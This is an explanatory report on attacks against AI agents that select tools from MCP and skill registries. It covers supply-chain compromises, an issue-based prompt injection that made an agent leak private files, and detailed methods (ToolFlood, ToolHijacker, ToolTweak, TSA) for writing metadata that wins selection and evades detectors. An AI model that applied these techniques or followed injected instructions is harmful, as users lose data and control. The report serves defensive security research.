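# Security threats to AI agents that choose tools from third-party ecosystems

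## How an agent comes to run a stranger's tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and using each result to decide what to do next. The model itself produces only text, so to act it must call a tool, which is a function that other software runs. Every tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters, which are the inputs the model supplies when it calls the tool. The publisher writes all three, which make up the tool's metadata.

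Until late 2024, developers mostly connected each AI application to each outside service by hand. Strategize Your Career's *What's New in MCP in 2026* describes this as needing M times N separate connectors for M models and N data sources. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. Now a publisher writes one program, an MCP server, and any application that supports the standard can use the tools it offers. This creates a security problem because the publisher and user are usually strangers, and the agent picks a tool by reading the publisher's description of it.

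### Tools, servers, skills and registries

An MCP server can run on the user's own machine or on a computer that the publisher controls. *MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic, shows about the smallest possible server. It offers one tool, a function named "add", with the description "Add two numbers" and two whole-number parameters. A software library builds this metadata from the opening lines of the function, and the model never receives the line that does the adding. In the article's second listing, that line contains a mistake that can't be detected from the metadata. The parameters are num_1 and num_2, but the code returns a + b, so it would stop with an error.

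A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. According to OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft list of risks from a nonprofit security foundation, skills run with the full privileges of the agent that loads them. They are also harder to monitor than MCP tools. When an agent calls an MCP tool, the client can log the parameters sent and the response returned. Defenders can see an agent load a skill, but they can't log how the text then affects the model's reasoning. Noma Security, the firm behind the analysis in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), argues that most organisations have so far governed only MCP tools, whose use they can observe.

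The client, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the application that runs the model, loads the tools and carries out the tool calls. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls this application the host and uses "client" for the connector inside it that handles a single server, but security researchers often use "client" for the whole application. Users find servers and skills in public listings called registries. A registry with a storefront is called a marketplace. According to OWASP, publishing on the skill registry ClawHub required only one instruction file and a week-old GitHub account.

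Use of MCP has grown fast. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds inflate download counts, so tool calls are a better measure of use. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connections, according to ITmedia's report on a talk by Soria Parra, *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*.

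Counts of available tools vary by listing. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 tools in the registry mcp.so and more than 934,000 in SkillsMP, which lists skills. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 servers on MCP Market. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company Ox Security analysed over 15,000 servers. A combined total would mean little because the listings probably overlap and one server can offer many tools, but the counts show a scale of roughly tens of thousands of servers and close to a million skills.

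### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "email this invoice to the buyer" into a client with several servers connected.

Before the user makes a request, someone has installed the servers, and the client has asked each one for its tools and received a list of metadata written entirely by the server's publisher. The client could check this text, but the Model Context Protocol does not require it to. When Huang and colleagues tested seven major clients, five had no static check of the metadata. Under the protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can both offer a tool called send_email.

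A client with a modest number of tools can give the model all their metadata at the start of a session, which Beretta and colleagues describe as the typical arrangement. As the number of tools grows, so does the amount of text the model has to process. Strategize Your Career reports that the metadata took up more than 70,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before developers turned to tool search. Tool search adds a retriever, which compares the request with the metadata and passes on a short list, the slate. For the invoice, it might return five tools whose descriptions mention email or billing. The client's developer chose the retriever, but the tools' publishers wrote the text it searches, and a good match between request and description doesn't show what the code does.

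The language model then reads the slate of tools alongside the user's request and picks one. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them based on its own understanding of the situation. Suppose the user wants to email an invoice, and the slate holds send_email, from the user's mail provider, and send_invoice_email, from an unknown publisher. The second sounds closer to the job, and the model can do little more than compare the two descriptions.

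Publishers may also attach behaviour labels, which the protocol calls annotations, to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. According to the same post, most clients take installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinction. These clients therefore give a label from an unknown publisher as much weight as one from the user's own bank.

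After picking a tool, the model writes the arguments, which are the values for the tool's parameters, here the buyer's address, a subject line, a short message and the invoice. The tool's publisher chose the parameters, and they can call for more information than the job needs. This is the last point at which a person can stop the call. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse. Huang and colleagues found the approval windows a weak safeguard. In Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline, users have to scroll sideways to read long values in full, and people who approve calls all day stop checking them.

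The client now sends the call to the server, which runs the publisher's code and any packages by other people that it depends on. As Hu and colleagues point out, a tool does not automatically receive the user's prompt or the session record; it receives what the model put into the arguments. A tool on the user's machine, however, also inherits the agent's access to files, which often include stored passwords and keys. Someone could read a local tool's code before running it, but this isn't possible when the publisher offers the tool only as a remote service. Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled, where outsiders cannot verify the deployed code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* does not make clear whether that percentage covers all the servers Ox studied or only those it had flagged as suspicious.

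Finally the tool returns a result, "Message sent", which also comes from the publisher's code. The model reads it and tells the user that the invoice is on its way. A tool that sends the invoice but also forwards a copy to its publisher can have the same name, description and parameters as an honest tool, and return the same result. The mail server's logs or a network monitor might expose the extra copy, but both checks lie outside the call. Within the call, the agent sees only the tool's metadata and returned results, not what the tool actually does.

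### Five parties who can do harm

Huang and colleagues consider a single adversary who "deploys or compromises" a server. These are better treated as two adversaries, with some others added, because a defence that stops one may be useless against another.

| Party | Access | Knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a new malicious tool | Writes the metadata and the code, and lists the tool in a registry | The protocol and common kinds of task, but not the particular agent or request | To get the tool chosen, then take data, money or control of the machine |
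| Publisher who turns hostile later | The same, plus users who have already approved the tool | How people use the tool, and whatever they send to it | To exploit trust that an earlier, harmless version earned |
| Hijacker of an honest publisher or registry | A stolen account, or control of a registry or of a package inside the tool | The honest tool's reputation and the way its releases reach users | To reach another publisher's users at once |
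| Outsider who controls content | A web page, ticket or document that the agent will read, but no tool | Roughly what the agent reads and which tools it may hold | To steer the agent to a bad tool, or to misuse a good one |
| Honest publisher with careless code | Everything an ordinary publisher has | Often unaware of the flaw | No hostile aim; someone else exploits the flaw |

Hu and colleagues study the publisher of a new malicious tool, who succeeds only if users install the tool, the agent selects it and its code does harm. In their model, the attacker cannot see the victim's agent or tasks, so the attacker publishes the tool and waits for an agent to use it. Publishing many tools improves the attacker's chances. OWASP describes a January 2026 campaign, ClawHavoc, in which 12 publisher accounts released 1,184 malicious skills.

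The standard example of a publisher who turned malicious is postmark-mcp, an MCP server package. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that leaked data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Tools that are malicious from the start seem to be more common. In Ox Security's data, 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version the company observed. But Ox gathered its data between July and October 2026, so a server that turned malicious before Ox first observed it would count as malicious from the start. The figure also doesn't measure the number of victims, and tools that turn malicious later may do more damage even if they are rarer. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers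 who cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials only later, and reports that one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

An attacker who hijacks a trusted package can reach many users within hours. In March 2026, a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, stayed on the Python registry PyPI for three hours. Help Net Security reports that people and automated systems downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in that period. They had reasonably chosen a well-known package from an honest publisher, and an agent better at judging tool descriptions would have made the same choice.

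An attacker who supplies no tool can still misdirect an agent whose tools all work as their publishers intended. Beretta and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which an attacker posts an issue, a public comment on a software project, that contains instructions for an agent. When a developer asks an agent to check the open issues, it reads and follows the instructions, collects files from the developer's private projects and publishes them in the public one.

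The remaining cause is carelessness, and estimates of how common it is vary widely. Beretta and colleagues cite research from March 2025 in which 43% of the tested MCP servers had command injection flaws, which let a crafted input make the server run an attacker's commands. A survey of 1,899 open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues summarise, found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2%. The samples differed, and the tests seem to have differed too, so neither figure is a safe estimate for today's registries. To exploit a command injection flaw, someone has to get crafted input to the server. An outsider is well placed to do this because the agent may copy the outsider's text into a tool's argument.

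### Hidden commands and plain persuasion

Much of the research on agent security concerns hidden commands. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark some of them as commands and the rest as information. An attacker who gets text into the stream can therefore try to command the agent, and the name of the attack depends on where the text is. In indirect prompt injection, the command is in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. In tool-output poisoning, it is in a tool's result, and in tool poisoning, it is in the tool's metadata.

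External content and tool results can be hard to separate, because a legitimate tool that fetches a hostile web page returns the page's commands as part of its result. It is useful to distinguish them by who wrote the text, since a user can remove a poisoned tool but not every hostile page a stranger might write. Clients commonly load tool metadata at the start of a session, before any results arrive, so a poisoned description can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

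Writers do not use the term "tool poisoning" consistently. Huang and colleagues class it as a form of indirect prompt injection. OWASP's risk list for MCP extends it to cover compromised tools and their outputs, as well as misleading context. Two surveys that report rates of tool poisoning may therefore have counted different things.

Many threats from third-party tools need no command to the agent. Beretta and colleagues give the example of a file-reading tool whose publisher describes it as a secure and reliable replacement for the standard one and recommends it wherever clarity and compliance matter. That text contains no order for a filter to catch, but it is false, because the code skips the access checks that the description advertises. A publisher can also give a tool a name close to a famous one, or change the code and leave the description alone, without giving any orders. The same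 article describes how a model may put private details in a parameter named for a summary of its environment, though no sentence asks for them.

Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills it flagged. The company reasonably presents this as a new attack path, though nearly four in five of the flagged servers were flagged for other reasons.

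### Where the OWASP lists put these risks

OWASP, best known for its ranked lists of software risks, now has four that touch on AI agents. The oldest covers applications built on language models. Its 2026 edition still ranks prompt injection first, but it treats the model as one component of an application. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that, once the model can call tools and set off consequences, the project leads say the risk belongs on a separate list for agents.

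That list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dates from December 2025, and four of its entries matter most here. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) as malicious content changing the agent's goal, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) as the agent misusing a legitimate tool. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers credentials that the agent leaks or uses beyond their purpose. Attacks by hostile publishers and hijackers fall mainly under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04). According to Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, this entry covers tool definitions, agent registries and update channels as well as ordinary software packages.

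Some attacks are hard to classify. OWASP (2025) gave the "GitHub MCP exploit" as its example of a supply chain vulnerability. This appears to be the Invariant Labs demonstration, in which no part of the supply chain was hostile or compromised. If so, the case fits better under goal hijack.

OWASP's MCP list, still in beta, has separate entries for tool poisoning (MCP03), tampering with software dependencies (MCP04), command injection (MCP05) and prompt injection through content (MCP06), so it at least separates careless publishers from hostile ones. The skills list, at version 0.5 in June 2026, rates malicious skills and supply chain compromise as critical, insecure metadata (including the impersonation of known brands) as high, and update drift as only medium. Two months later, TechRadar reported that cloned skills had turned malicious after release, which makes the medium rating for update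 drift look low.

In the plainest case, an agent selects a tool because its publisher wrote a more appealing description than an honest rival did. None of the twenty titles in the MCP and skills lists names this case. OWASP's wording for MCP03, which mentions "misleading, or biased context", comes closest. The case fits better in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026), which divides attacks on the tool supply chain into discovery, implementation and invocation, and so treats tool discovery as a separate target.

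## How a tool gets itself found and chosen

When a client uses tool search, a retriever returns a shortlist of tools and a language model, the selector, picks one of them. Since 2025, several research groups have shown that a publisher can write metadata that gets a tool shortlisted or picked, without breaking into any system and often without including instructions to the model.

### Filling the slate

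Most retrievers use similarity search. An embedding model turns text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The retriever computes a vector for every tool's metadata in advance. When a request arrives, it computes a vector for the request and returns the few tools whose vectors are closest, usually five in the studies below. Retrievers usually measure closeness by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge.

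The model chooses from a shortlist of fixed length. If the shortlist holds five tools and one publisher has five entries that are closer to the request than any legitimate tool, the model can only choose among that publisher's tools. Choosing more carefully does not help, because the shortlist contains no alternatives.

The crude way to fill the slate is to list the same tool many times under slightly different names, but a registry can find and remove near-duplicates. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) uses varied entries instead. An entry covers a request if the cosine distance between the two is at most 0.3. People phrase the same need in similar ways, so one well-placed entry can cover many requests. The attacker looks for a small set of entries that covers every expected request five times, once for each place on the slate.

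The attack has two phases. For each task, such as checking whether an email address is valid, Jawad and Brunel took 100 example requests. They repeatedly drew 20 of these at random and had a language model write ten tool names and descriptions relevant to all 20. After 1,000 rounds they had 10,000 candidates. They then built the flood one entry at a time, always adding the candidate that covered the most requests still short of five. In symbols, the attacker has a budget of B entries and tries to maximise

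Σ min(5, N(q)), summed over all requests q,

where N(q) is the number of chosen entries that cover request q. The cap of five means that a sixth entry near the same request earns nothing, so the attacker spends the budget elsewhere.

Jawad and Brunel tested the result on ToolBench, a research collection of 11,759 tools, using ten tasks and 50 new requests per task. The attacker needed an average of 145 entries to cover a task, about 1.2% of the collection. The attacker's entries filled the whole slate for 91% of requests, and the selector called one of them for about 95%. When the researchers added 200 entries that weren't aimed at any task, the success rate was 1% or less, so the attack depends on where the entries are placed and very little on how many there are.

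The 145 entries give an attacker control of only one kind of task, so controlling ten unrelated tasks would take well over a thousand. Smaller floods are less reliable. With 30 entries per task, the agent called an attacker's tool for between 62% and 100% of requests, depending on the task, but the flood filled the slate for only 16% to 72%. In other tests on ToolBench, also with 30 entries per task, the flood filled the slate for 69% to 88% of requests, so the effect of a small flood is hard to estimate.

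The attacker needs to know little about the target. Jawad and Brunel assumed no access to the deployed retriever or to the honest tools' metadata. In the main test they measured distances with the retriever's own embedding model, but the attack also worked in further tests with a different one. A small free model did about as well for this as a large commercial one. Guessing the slate's size correctly matters more. A flood built for five places filled only 52% of slates when the real slate had ten, although the agent still called an attacker's tool for 80% of requests.

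The study also tested six defences against a flood of 100 entries. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the selector. A filter for prompt injection made no difference, because the entries contain no commands. Removing near-duplicates lowered success only to 83.6%, because the entries are varied. Reordering results for variety lowered it to 74.6%, and adding a reputation score lowered it to 68.8%. The best defence was a limit of two tools per publisher on any slate, which cut success to 41.4% and prevented the attacker from filling an entire slate. However, an attacker with three accounts could still fill five places, and the ClawHavoc campaign that OWASP describes used 12 accounts.

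All of this assumes the agent searches an open catalogue. A client that searches only the servers a user has installed is harder to flood, since the user must first install something hostile. But installing an MCP server brings in every tool it offers, so one server with several dozen tools might crowd a slate by itself. Jawad and Brunel did not test that case. The limit per publisher should work well against such a server, since all its tools would come from one source.

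### Wording that wins the choice

A publisher whose tool is listed alongside honest competitors needs the model to prefer that tool's description. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) first tried adding a sentence to the start of a tool's description that called the tool the best in the world. In nearly all tests, the models chose that tool every time, even though five other servers offered the same function.

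A human reviewer could easily spot such a boast, so Wang and colleagues also developed a less obvious attack, GAPMA. A language model rewrites the description in one of four advertising styles (authoritative, emotional, exaggerated or subliminal), then revises it over several rounds, keeping the versions that look least suspicious. With six equivalent servers, an even split would give each one 16.67% of requests. The server using GAPMA received an average of 91.88% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 22.19% on GPT-4o. The authoritative style, which suggests that experts recommend the tool, worked best overall. These averages are rough because the researchers used only ten requests per server, and many individual results were either 0% or 100%.

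GAPMA never checks whether a model would pick the rewritten tool. Later attacks add this check, which makes them much stronger. The attacker sets up a stand-in for the victim's agent, offers it the candidate tool beside ordinary ones, sends it typical requests and counts how often it picks the candidate. A second language model then uses the results to write new versions of the candidate. The attacker needs to know only which tool the stand-in picked, so the stand-in can be a commercial model behind a public interface.

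Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, give a formula for deciding which versions to keep. The starting point is a candidate's selection rate, P:

P = (test requests for which the agent picks the candidate) / (all test requests)

Each candidate descends from an earlier version, its parent, and the formula also rewards improvement over that parent:

V = P(candidate) + λ × [P(candidate) − P(parent)]

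The constant λ sets how much a description's improvement over its parent adds to its score. If λ is 1, a description that the agent picks 60% of the time, up from 55% for its parent, scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Another that the agent picks 50% of the time, up from 20%, scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 and ranks higher. The attacker keeps the second description because its line of rewrites is improving quickly and may soon overtake the first. In each round, the language model writes a batch of new versions of every surviving description, and the highest-scoring ones go on to the next round. The process stops when a description reaches a target selection rate or after a set number of rounds.

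Mo and colleagues got their tool called in 81% to 95% of trials when they knew the agent's field and its tools. Without that knowledge, the rate varied far more by model, from 23% on GPT-4o-mini to 83% on Gemma 3. The agents still completed their tasks, at rates of 86% or more in the informed attack, so a user would have had little reason to notice.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that designs a single tool entry to be both retrieved and selected. It splits the tool's description into two parts. The first summarises the requests that the attacker expects, which places the entry near them in the similarity search. The attacker tunes the second against a stand-in model until that model picks the tool. Without access to the real retriever, selector or tool collection, Shi and colleagues wrote five example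 requests for each task and invented four rival tools for each request.

They then removed each part in turn, on one task with GPT-4o as the selector. With only the summary, the entry reached the slate every time, but GPT-4o picked it for just 5% of requests. With only the tuned part, the entry reached the slate for 65% of requests and GPT-4o picked it for 63%, or nearly every time it appeared. With both parts, GPT-4o picked it for 99% of requests. A single entry is therefore enough to reach the slate, and an attacker needs many entries only to keep legitimate tools off it. Even in a collection of 9,650 tools, a single entry reached the slate for more than 95% of requests.

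*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied a better-informed publisher who can read every rival's metadata and gets usage figures and sample requests from the platform. The publisher rewrites the tool's name and description for ten rounds and keeps the best version. With five equivalent tools, the rewritten tool's average selection rate on DeepSeek's chat model rose from about 20% to 81%. On the other five models, it reached between 34% and 74%. The attack still achieved around 60% with no knowledge of rivals or requests, compared with around 80% with full knowledge.

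Sneh and colleagues compared their tailored attack with a fixed block of praise, adapted from earlier work by Faghih and colleagues, that claims the tool is effective, well maintained and widely trusted. This praise, worded the same for any tool, beat the tailored attack on five of the six models and reached 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini. A dishonest publisher may not need any optimisation if nobody checks the listing.

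### TSA and the newest models tested

TSA, from *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), is the most effective of these attacks in a direct comparison. The attacker uses a model to rewrite an honest tool's description and tests the rewrites on a stand-in model, Llama 3.3 70B. TSA differs from the Attractive Metadata Attack mainly in giving the rewriting model more detailed feedback. The feedback records whether the stand-in picked the attacker's tool, the honest tool, an unrelated tool or none, and each outcome leads to a different kind of revision. If the stand-in picked none, for example, the description has probably strayed too far from the task. The rewriting model also gets earlier successes and failures side by side, with a score for how natural each text reads.

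This extra guidance more than doubled the success rate on the stand-in, from 40% with plain requests for rephrasings to 88.65% with the full method. The full method takes about four and a half minutes per tool. TSA averaged 83.23% across all models and 81.91% across the four it had not been tuned against. Its best result was 92.13%, on GPT-5.

Dai and colleagues also ran the older attacks on the same tools and models. The table gives results on GPT-5 and on Qwen3.8-27B, which dates from August 2026. Each cell shows the result for tools from real MCP servers first, then for MetaTool, an older research collection.

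| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| TSA | 92.13% / 90.07% | 75.18% / 75.18% |
| ToolHijacker | 80.85% / 88.65% | 71.63% / 62.41% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67.38% / 63.83% | 73.76% / 51.06% |
| GAPMA | 36.17% / 51.06% | 24.82% / 34.04% |

The agent had ten tools to choose from, but only one honest tool matched the request. An agent choosing at random between that tool and the attacker's copy would pick the copy half the time. GAPMA therefore did no better than chance here, while TSA's average was about 33 points above it. Dai and colleagues also tested TSA on Llama against three matching honest tools. Its success rate fell to 75.88%, but chance fell to 25%, so the attacker's advantage over chance grew to about 51 points.

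Better tool use doesn't seem to protect a model. Without an attack, GPT-5 and Qwen3.8 both picked the correct tool for 91% to 93% of requests, yet TSA succeeded against GPT-5 at least 90% of the time. This makes sense because the copied description fits the request as well as the original does, so skill at matching requests to descriptions can't separate them. TSA's lower success rate against Qwen3.8 shows that models differ in how vulnerable they are to such wording. GPT-5 was more than a year old when Dai and colleagues published, and none of these studies tested a newer frontier model from a leading American laboratory.

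The original studies are hard to compare with one another because they gave the attacker different information and counted different things as success.

| Attack | Models that made the choice | Tools on offer | What the attacker knows | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFlood | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini | Slate of 5 from 11,759 | Example requests | Agent calls any of the attacker's tools | 95–96% |
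| GAPMA | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B | 6 with the same function | The tool's original description | Agent picks the attacker's server | 22–92% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, GPT-4o-mini | The usual tools of ten job scenarios | The agent's field and tools | Agent calls the attacker's tool during the task | 81–96% |
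| ToolHijacker | Eight, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B | Slate of 5 from 199 or 9,650 | The kind of task | Agent picks the attacker's tool | 70–100% |
| ToolTweak | DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 equivalent | Rivals' metadata, sample requests, usage figures | Share of requests won in the best of ten rounds | 34–82% |
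| TSA | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-5 | 10, with one honest match | Public tools and the MCP specification | Agent picks the copy over the honest tool | 74–92% |

### Why filters miss these descriptions

Detectors for malicious tools mostly look for commands, and a persuasive description doesn't need to contain any. Dai and colleagues ran TSA's descriptions through five detectors. No detector flagged more than 4.25% of the descriptions for tools from real MCP servers, or more than 6.36% of those for MetaTool. They also asked 20 people to rank descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). TSA's descriptions averaged 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. With so few people, the study could have missed a small difference, but an obvious one would have shown up, as it did for ToolHijacker's descriptions, which averaged 2.68.

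Studies conflict on how easily ToolHijacker's tool descriptions can be detected. Shi and colleagues wrote that the descriptions contain no obvious instructions, and the detectors they tried missed most of them. When Dai and colleagues reran the attack, it produced descriptions with phrases that openly told the model to always choose the tool. A language model that they asked to look for malicious descriptions caught 85.3% of these on one collection and 78.7% on the other. The results probably differ because Shi and colleagues used detectors that look for garbled text or text that diverts a model from its task, and a fluent order to choose a particular tool is neither.

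A stricter filter causes trouble for honest publishers. When Dai and colleagues tested PromptLocate, a recent prompt-injection detector, it flagged every honest description. A tool description has to say what the tool does and when to use it, so it always looks somewhat like an instruction. Wang and colleagues got a similar result using language models as judges. The models flagged 10% of the original honest descriptions and none of those GAPMA had rewritten in the authoritative style.

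A filter for unnatural text would have flagged more honest tool descriptions than manipulated ones in tests by Sneh and colleagues. They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, and their attack's descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the honest ones. The manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, though, and length and perplexity together separated most of them from the honest ones. A publisher who knew of such a filter could presumably write shorter descriptions.

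A client can also rewrite every description in neutral language before the model sees it. When Sneh and colleagues tried this, the fixed block of praise lost most of its effect, with its success rate falling to between 20% and 38%. ToolTweak's fell less, from 81.6% to 48.6% on DeepSeek and from 73.6% to 63.3% on gpt-oss. Its wording mixes persuasion with claims about what the tool does, which a rewriter can't remove without also removing information the model needs. The attack had also changed tool names, which the rewriting left alone. When the attacker tuned the attack against this defence, success on DeepSeek rose again to 59.7%.

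### Unfair competition and malicious winners

Suppose five equally good weather tools split 1,000 requests a month evenly, so each gets 200. One publisher then rewrites its tool's description, and that tool's share rises from 20% to 81%, the level ToolTweak reached on DeepSeek. The other four tools now split the remaining 190 requests, an average of 47.5 each. They have lost about three quarters of their traffic without any change in their quality, and their publishers lose the same share of income if they charge by the call.

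This harm is commercial. The chosen weather tool may be a good one that gives the user a correct forecast, perhaps at a higher price. Sneh and colleagues treat the attacker as an ordinary publisher competing in a marketplace, and they compare the practice to search engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that search engines rank them higher. Wang and colleagues also assume a publisher who wants fees or advertising income. The practice is hard to distinguish from normal marketing, since every publisher is entitled to describe its tool well.

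Persuading an agent to choose a tool harms security when the tool is malicious and steals data or does something else its description omits. Mo, Shi and Dai and their colleagues study attackers who do this. The user's loss depends on what the tool does after the agent calls it, and a single call may be enough to cause that loss.

These harms call for different defences. Sneh and colleagues define an ideal outcome as one in which the agent uses all capable tools equally. That would solve the problem for the four honest weather publishers. If the fifth tool is malicious, an equal split still sends it one request in five. Assuming independent choices, the chance that the agent calls it at least once in ten requests is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Equal selection slows a malicious tool a little, but someone still has to remove it.

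Estimates of the commercial damage are poor. Wang and colleagues put the unfair gain from manipulated web search servers alone at roughly $200,000 to $250,000 a year. Most of this comes from Brave Search, for which they assume 170,000 installations, with 1% of users paying and each paying user making ten calls a day at $5 per 1,000 calls. Those inputs give $31,025 a year, but the paper prints $310,250 and carries the tenfold error into its total.

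The advantage of manipulating a description might shrink if every publisher did it. In a test limited to time servers, Wang and colleagues put two honest servers among six manipulated ones. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose an honest server every time and explained that they preferred the most straightforward tool, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a manipulated one. But when Dai and colleagues ran a similar contest between an honest description and five manipulated versions, the agent picked TSA's version 50.4% of the time, about three times its even share. When many descriptions are manipulated, models may avoid the ones that advertise loudly but still choose one that reads like an honest description.

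### Bias without an attacker

Agents favour some tools over others even when nobody is trying to influence them, and Sneh and colleagues found strong initial preferences of this kind. ToolTweak's baseline of about 20% can hide these preferences, because if an agent picks one of five tools for every request, the average selection rate is 20% even when one tool gets every call. Wang and colleagues' 16.67% baseline for GAPMA likewise assumes that models choose evenly among honest servers, which they did not measure.

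Some of these preferences have nothing to do with quality. In early tests, Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 strongly favoured whichever tool came first in the list, so they shuffled the order in their main experiments. They also found drastically different selection rates for two tools that were identical except for a final 1 or 2 in their names, and suspect that the model treats the number as a ranking. Long and complicated parameter lists also affected selection, because some models struggled to produce a call at all.

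These were side observations in a study of attacks, so they are weak evidence of how large such biases are across current models. The client controls the order of the list and can easily shuffle it, but publishers choose the names and can test them as easily as descriptions. An honest publisher might also gain or lose most of its calls because of the name it happened to choose. So a registry can't conclude that a publisher cheated just because its tool gets 80% of the traffic in its category.

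### How often agents face such a contest

Most of these attacks would gain an attacker nothing if the agent had no equivalent tools to choose between, as when a user installs only one mail server and one calendar server. This objection is hard to dismiss because none of the studies measured how many competing tools real users install. Wang and colleagues assumed for their estimate that 80% of users install at least one competing tool and that 40% install five. They give no data for either number, and the second seems high for a person who just wants to search the web. Dai and colleagues say, plausibly, that users may install tools with overlapping functions, but they give no count either.

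The objection weakens the commercial case most. A publisher can take calls from a rival only when the same agent has access to both tools, so if few users install rivals, there is little money to gain. But if a user has installed a malicious tool and no alternative, the agent will call it for every matching request without needing to be persuaded. If there is one honest alternative, the agent faces the same choice as in TSA's main tests, where the attacker usually won.

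Tools can also overlap without the user intending it. A server installed for one purpose brings all its other tools, and some may duplicate functions the client already has, such as web search or reading files. When an agent searches an open catalogue for itself, every publisher in it competes for every request. ToolFlood assumes this arrangement, but Jawad and Brunel do not say how many deployed agents use it.

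Dai and colleagues came closest to a real-world trial. They published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform, connected it to the coding assistant Cline and simulated a user's requests. The agent picked their tool every time. Because they had installed the server themselves, the trial did not test whether a stranger would install it.

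## Measuring how often the choice goes wrong

An attack success rate describes one attack on one set-up, and it can change a lot when either changes. When Dai and colleagues ran both attacks on GPT-5 with the same tools, TSA succeeded more than twice as often as GAPMA, so a company that had tested only against GAPMA would have badly underestimated its risk. The rate also depends on which tools are available. The crudest attack in that comparison, which tags a tool's description as important, succeeded against GPT-5 in 43% of trials with tools from real MCP servers but in 77% with tools from MetaTool. TSA's rate on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 89% to 80% when the agent had 20 tools to choose from instead of 10, and rose to 95% when the attacker published three tools instead of one.

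A defence that lowers one attack's success rate may have blocked only that attack. *Your Agent Can't Read the Code It's Running*, a blog post by the developer of the LLMCert-T test, argues that a 70% success rate does not show what a stronger or even slightly different attacker could achieve. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) presents LLMCert-T, earlier called ToolCert, as a way to address this problem. The test's attacker gets up to ten attempts at each request and learns from the agent's choices. The test then gives a statistical limit on how often the agent withstands all ten attempts.

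### How one trial works

The tool pool holds 300 tools from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. For each request, a retriever narrows the pool to ten tools and the selector picks one. The requests are reworded versions of the originals, set inside a short story, so the agent has to work out what the person wants.

The attacker first sends the request to the agent and notes which tool it picks. A language model then writes metadata for five new tools, using the agent's pick as a reference. Depending on the attack, it may copy that tool's parameters or add a word such as "v2" or "official". The five tools join the pool, the retriever builds a new slate and the selector chooses again. If the choice is right, the attacker sees which tool won and has the model write five more, with instructions to make them more persuasive. A wrong choice ends the trial as a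 failure, and the agent passes if it chooses correctly in all ten rounds.

An automated judge decides whether each choice was right. It first checks the tool's name against a list of acceptable answers for that request and rejects any tool not on the list. If the name passes, the model Qwen2.5-72B compares the tool's metadata with a reference answer, which the agent never sees. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 186 of 200 sampled trials.

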